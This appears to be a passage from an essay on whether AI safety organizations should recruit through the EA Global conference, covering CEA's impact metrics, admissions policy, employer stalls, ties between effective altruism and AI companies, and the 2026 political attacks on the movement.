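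Even if every attendee answered the survey, they would still be a self-selected group. People apply because they expect the conference to help them, and CEA admits those who seem able to benefit from it. Many would have looked for AI safety jobs that year anyway. CEA found that attendees who have more one-on-ones make more connections, but noted that the cause is unclear, since sociable or sought-after people may have more of both.

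CEA also asks attendees to compare EA Global with how they would otherwise have spent their time, and they rate it as five to six times more valuable. This is a strong endorsement from the people who chose to come, but weaker evidence of what the conference changed, because attendees have to guess what they would have done without it. A commenter on Rodriguez's study pointed out that people may credit an event with a job or grant they would have got anyway. They may also undervalue a change of goals that turns out to be very important.

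### Counting people in high-impact jobs

A member of CEA's events team has said that EA Global should in theory aim for valuable changes of plan per dollar, but in practice the team mostly tracks connections, attendance and ratings. CEA now also counts people in jobs it considers high-impact. *CEA is growing again* reports that this count rose from about 2,250 in 2024 to about 2,700 in 2025.

To be included, someone must have taken part in a CEA programme in the previous three calendar years and held a high-impact job in the current year. CEA identifies the jobs from public LinkedIn data, so it doesn't depend on people answering a survey. But clicking a link in the movement's newsletter counts as taking part, so someone can be included without having attended EA Global.

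Most of the increase came from people who had already used CEA's programmes and then got a high-impact job. About 30% came from people who already had such jobs and took part in a CEA programme for the first time. If the rise was 450 people, roughly 315 of them moved into these jobs. The 2025 total is partly an estimate, because a problem at CEA's data supplier stopped data collection in November, and CEA projected the earlier trend to the end of the year.

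CEA explicitly does not claim that its programmes caused all these career changes, since many other organizations help people make them. Someone might read the newsletter, get advice from 80,000 Hours, complete MATS and join an AI safety organization, and CEA would count them even if the newsletter had made no difference. The count could also rise just because employers were hiring more people. CEA treats the count as a rough guide to trends and believes that the 2025 figure mostly reflects its work in 2023 and 2024.

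The published count does not separate AI safety from other causes, or EA Global attendees from people who used other programmes. It cannot show how many people entered AI safety after attending EA Global, or whether they did so because of the conference. *AI Safety Career Fair and Builders Summit SF Retrospective* gives results from a smaller event, where 72% of respondents reported some positive effect on their AI safety plans. 56% had new leads or connections, and 16% were pursuing something they had not considered before. These results are also early and self-reported, but they concern AI safety specifically.

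In *Building sustainable momentum* (2026), CEA leaders Zach and Oscar wrote that CEA still needs better evaluation to judge its overall cost-effectiveness and what it gains from extra spending. Rory Fenton, who joined in January 2026 to lead this work, called measuring CEA's effect on career changes and donations a top priority.

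## Whether AI safety should recruit through an effective altruism conference

Better measurement would not settle whether AI safety organizations should recruit at EA Global. The conference may lead to jobs for many attendees and still fail to reach others who would do the work just as well. Recruiting there also associates a field that needs wide support with one movement, which made powerful enemies in 2026.

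### Who gets in

In July 2023 Vara Raturi objected to the admissions criteria in a comment on Rodriguez's analysis of what attendees gain from events. Raturi described an AI safety researcher who has never taken an EA course, been to an EA event or read the movement's main books, but who wants a job where the same skills would do more good. Raturi thought the application shut out talented people like this because it asked about familiarity with ideas such as longtermism, but acknowledged possibly misjudging how much that familiarity counted.

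Rodriguez replied that CEA usually gave a lot of weight to experience in one of the movement's causes. CEA often accepted people who worked in such a cause and were curious about the community.

This answers most of the objection for someone who already works in AI safety. It helps less for an engineer or civil servant with no background in AI safety or EA, and not at all for people who never apply, whose number can't be inferred from CEA's high approval rate. CEA has heard that even some people in its core target audience don't apply because they fear they wouldn't gain enough to justify the cost to CEA, and someone who has barely heard of EA has more reason to hesitate.

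CEA has since made two statements about its admissions bar that seem to conflict. In December 2024 its events team wrote that it had adjusted the bar to welcome people who might fill skills gaps in the community but had not yet engaged deeply with it. The team mentioned this, along with more outreach and travel grants, among its plans to raise in-person attendance to 3,500 in 2025. In February 2026 *CEA is growing again* reported that CEA had not changed the bar.

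The most likely explanation is that CEA changed its criteria in 2024 and kept them through 2025. CEA may also distinguish between lowering a standard and letting people meet it in another way. For example, a security specialist who knows little about EA could be as strong an applicant overall as a student who knows a lot. The growth in 2025 is poor evidence that more outsiders got in, because CEA attributed much of it to moving the East Coast conference to New York and sending more emails.

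There are reasons to keep some filter. CEA worries that growing too fast could attract bad actors and weaken the community's culture and reasoning. Recruiters also save time if they don't have to explain why AI might be dangerous. But knowledge of EA ideas is a useful test for an AI safety job only if it predicts good work, and whether it does probably depends on the job. Such knowledge seems more relevant to deciding which research a grantmaker should fund than to protecting the grantmaker's computers.

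### One cause or all of them

AI safety recruiters have reason to prefer a narrower conference, where a larger share of attendees is relevant to them. The Bay Area suited such a conference because Berkeley already had a cluster of AI safety organizations and training programmes. But CEA limited its Bay Area conference to global catastrophic risks only once, in 2024, and returned to covering all causes in February 2025.

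CEA gave two reasons for returning to a general conference. It had decided to build the community around EA's principles rather than particular causes, and a large majority of the 2024 attendees said they would have come to a general conference. This suggests that the theme attracted few extra people, so AI safety recruiters would lose little without it. They might still find it harder to pick out the right people in a more mixed crowd. Attendees' answers also can't show how many people working on poverty or farmed animals stayed away.

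A general conference gives recruiters access to people who haven't yet chosen AI safety. eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) quotes Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher who attended EA Global in New York that October. Brandes had found the movement's growing interest in AI "a little bit off-putting" and later decided this reaction was totally wrong. He did not credit the conference with changing his mind, but a scientist like him might never have gone to an AI safety career fair.

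The same is true of people from government. Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, recalls flying to California from a diplomatic post in West Africa for the movement's 2017 conference, a few months after reading a book about EA. Policy organizations need people with that kind of experience. Other employers are short of operations staff and managers, so they also have a reason to look beyond the field. Someone who has run the finances of a malaria charity could probably do the same for an AI safety group.

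The work may also become broader. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* argues that the movement should go well beyond traditional AI safety as it prepares for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can). The subjects it suggests include the welfare of AI systems, their character, their ability to persuade people, and the risk that a few people will use them to gain control. EA Global already attracts philosophers and people who work on animal welfare, so it looks like a good place to find staff for some of these subjects.

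*The soul of EA is in trouble* describes a wave of people who once called themselves effective altruists and now say only that they work on AI safety. They want to build organizations and political alliances on a scale that they think a niche ideology can't support. The post calls this a dangerous path. In *Why I think building EA is important for making AI go well*, the web programme director at 80,000 Hours argues that the web team should keep teaching EA ideas and encouraging people to join the community, even though 80,000 Hours now focuses on AI.

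One commenter on the effective altruism movement's forum argued on practical grounds for more distance between AI safety and the movement. The commenter reasoned that safety techniques will work only if AI companies everywhere adopt them, so the subject needs to be popular and uncontroversial, which is harder if people see it as a weird idea from effective altruists. The commenter was only guessing and did not want a complete break, since EA donors support the research and EA ideas lead people to it. Someone else replied that the movement was still a vital source of talent.

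Employers can already use more specialized events, such as CEA's Summit on Existential Security. This invitation-only event brings together established and emerging researchers, decision-makers and funders who work on reducing threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. It grew from 168 people in 2023 to 213 in 2024. When CEA asked attendees how likely they were to recommend it, they gave an average of 8.97 out of 10, compared with about 8.8 for that year's EA Globals. The difference is small, and the summit's guests are a much more select group. The summit looks well suited to finding a new director or agreeing on who will do what, but an unknown career changer is unlikely to be invited.

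AI safety career fairs are closer to what such a person needs. The 2026 fair in San Francisco seems to have mostly helped people who already had a plan, since few respondents were pursuing anything new to them. EA Global may be better at changing people's plans, though its published figures can't be compared directly with the fair's. Employers can use both, and events such as the AI safety mixer in Berkeley let them meet specialists away from the main crowd.

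### Which employers should have a stall

The companies that build the most advanced models are controversial at an EA conference, but most AI safety employers are not. One forum commenter complained that EA Global's job fairs and 80,000 Hours were recruiting people for jobs at OpenAI and DeepMind that had nothing to do with safety. Someone who had staffed the DeepMind stall at two EA Globals replied that it promoted alignment jobs, though the staff would also answer questions about the rest of the company, including jobs making its models more capable. This reply is the most direct evidence of what a company did at the conference, but it is one person's account of one stall.

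In 2024, *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* urged other EA organizations to drop OpenAI too, for example from EA Global's organization fair. It argued that OpenAI had behaved so badly, and so publicly, that the movement should stop giving it free marketing. The post was also wary of Anthropic, DeepMind and safety jobs at large AI companies in general, but it singled out OpenAI. It still favoured some intellectual and diplomatic contact. One supporter wanted to stigmatize all the leading AI companies, arguing that a listing gives them the movement's moral approval.

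Members of the group Stop AI disrupted a talk with CEA's chief executive at an EA Global and called him a murderer, according to a commenter who had asked a friend about it.

Limiting stalls to safety jobs would not satisfy people who think safety research itself does harm. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* argues that a visible safety team makes a company look responsible, which helps it recruit idealistic people to build more powerful models. Alignment techniques can also make those models easier to sell, and managers can move safety researchers to other work. If this is right, an excellent researcher hired through EA Global could make matters worse even while doing the advertised job.

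The main argument for working at an AI company is access to its models. In 2025, training one of the most advanced models took more than 100,000 specialized chips and hundreds of millions of dollars in computing, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Universities can't afford that, and the companies don't share the inner workings of their best models, so many researchers feel they have to join a company to work on them. The argument is strongest for research that requires changing how a model is trained, and weaker for law, policy and outside testing, where independence is part of an employee's value.

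Joe Carlsmith (2025) explained a move of this kind in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. He had worked at the grantmaker since early 2019 and led its research on the beliefs behind its priorities, especially about AI. His new job was to help design Claude's character and the document that sets out how it should behave. He planned to manage his finances so that he could comfortably leave the company or see its shares lose value, but acknowledged that his incentives might still be distorted. One commenter asked why he would accept shares at all, since he could lose a fortune if he concluded that a model was unsafe to release. Careful personal budgeting reduces this conflict of interest but doesn't remove it.

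Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, responded to the move with one word, "Sellout", according to *The moral critic of the AI industry*. *Please don't criticize EAs who "sell out" to OpenAI and Anthropic* objects to such remarks, arguing that effective altruists may criticize organizations but should leave each other's career choices alone unless someone asks for feedback. People may sincerely believe that a company has a good plan for reducing the risk, or they may just want the pay. This is a reasonable defence of individuals, but it doesn't show that their jobs make AI safer. The objection also applies less at EA Global, where attendees spend much of the weekend asking for career feedback, so a mentor who thinks a company job would do harm can tell them so.

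### Criticism of the movement's ties to the industry

Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, objects to the movement's closeness to AI companies and to its willingness to let AI take over humanity's future. Williams wants humanists to take the lead instead. Dan Hendrycks of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety expressed a similar fear in the same magazine, arguing that some utilitarians at AI companies imagine a cosmos full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to achieve it.

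Anthropic has close, well-documented ties to EA. Its early investors included Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, whom The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) counts among the AI safety movement's most influential donors. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was a key figure in EA's early days, though he now distances himself from it. His sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, is married to Holden Karnofsky, a leading proponent of EA who also works at the company. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, Shultz (2026) complained in *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* that the offering had made many employees with EA sympathies billionaires and multimillionaires.

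A writer on the EA movement's forum described a conflict of interest that might weaken oversight of AI companies. EA made AI safety a priority, so its members joined AI companies, some of which became enormously valuable. Those members now donate to EA organizations, including ones that evaluate the same companies. An evaluator that depends on these donations may hesitate to publish a damaging result. Another forum critic thought the movement had stopped scrutinizing Anthropic because so many members worked there.

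None of this is evidence about who finds work through EA Global. The documented cases mostly involve nonprofits and training programmes, and the conference's link to hiring at Anthropic is indirect. Still, the criticism raises a real problem with recruiting through acquaintances. Someone who has received advice, references and perhaps a job offer from people in one network may find it harder to criticize them later. This is a more serious concern for an organization that audits AI companies than for one that teaches beginners.

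Zachary Robinson, who heads CEA, told AFP in a report published by eNCA that AI safety currently gets the most emphasis in the movement but that it would be false to equate the two. Global health and development has received much more money than AI safety for years. Robinson's reply is a good answer to people who think EA is only about AI, but it doesn't address the conflict of interest.

### The political attacks of autumn 2026

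The Trump administration opposed EA for nearly the opposite reason, accusing it of obstructing the industry. On 9 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic because he feared that AI could cause human extinction. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #81* that public attention surged over the following days, as the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown. Trump rejected the idea. Scribner (2026) reports in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that senior administration figures had begun to attack EA by 15 September.

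The Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of sanctimoniously trying to force the military into submission, and a White House memo claimed that the movement put "shrimp over families", a dig at its concern for animals. In the spring, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI adviser, had already blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for public hostility to AI. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) describes the attacks as an attempt to discredit wider worries about AI before they lead to legislation. In a *Politico* poll, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, suggesting that those worries remained common.

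Peter Singer, a philosopher who helped launch effective altruism (EA), defended it in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (2026). He said that most people familiar with its ideas support it, and that the charity evaluator GiveWell had directed $1.4 billion in donations to programmes expected to save over 340,000 lives. Olvera argued that people were judging EA by its loudest minority, since many members, even in AI safety, don't believe that AI will kill everyone. These are good reasons to reject the caricature of EA, but neither is a reason for AI safety to recruit at an EA event.

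For some employers, the attacks are a practical problem even if they are unfair. A think tank that wants to advise this administration may find that officials distrust staff with visible EA ties, while a technical research group may hardly notice. The movement's membership, already a weakness for recruiting before September, adds to the difficulty. In a 2024 survey cited by Forlini, 70% of members leaned left and their average age was about 32, so an organization that recruited only among them would meet few conservatives or late-career officials.

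The attacks don't seem to have kept most people away from the conference. EA Global was held in New York about a month after they began, and Robinson pointed to the attendance there as a sign that the movement was growing again. But some attendees had probably made their plans before September, and people already in the movement are the least likely to be put off. A drop in interest among outsiders would show up first in applications from people new to EA.
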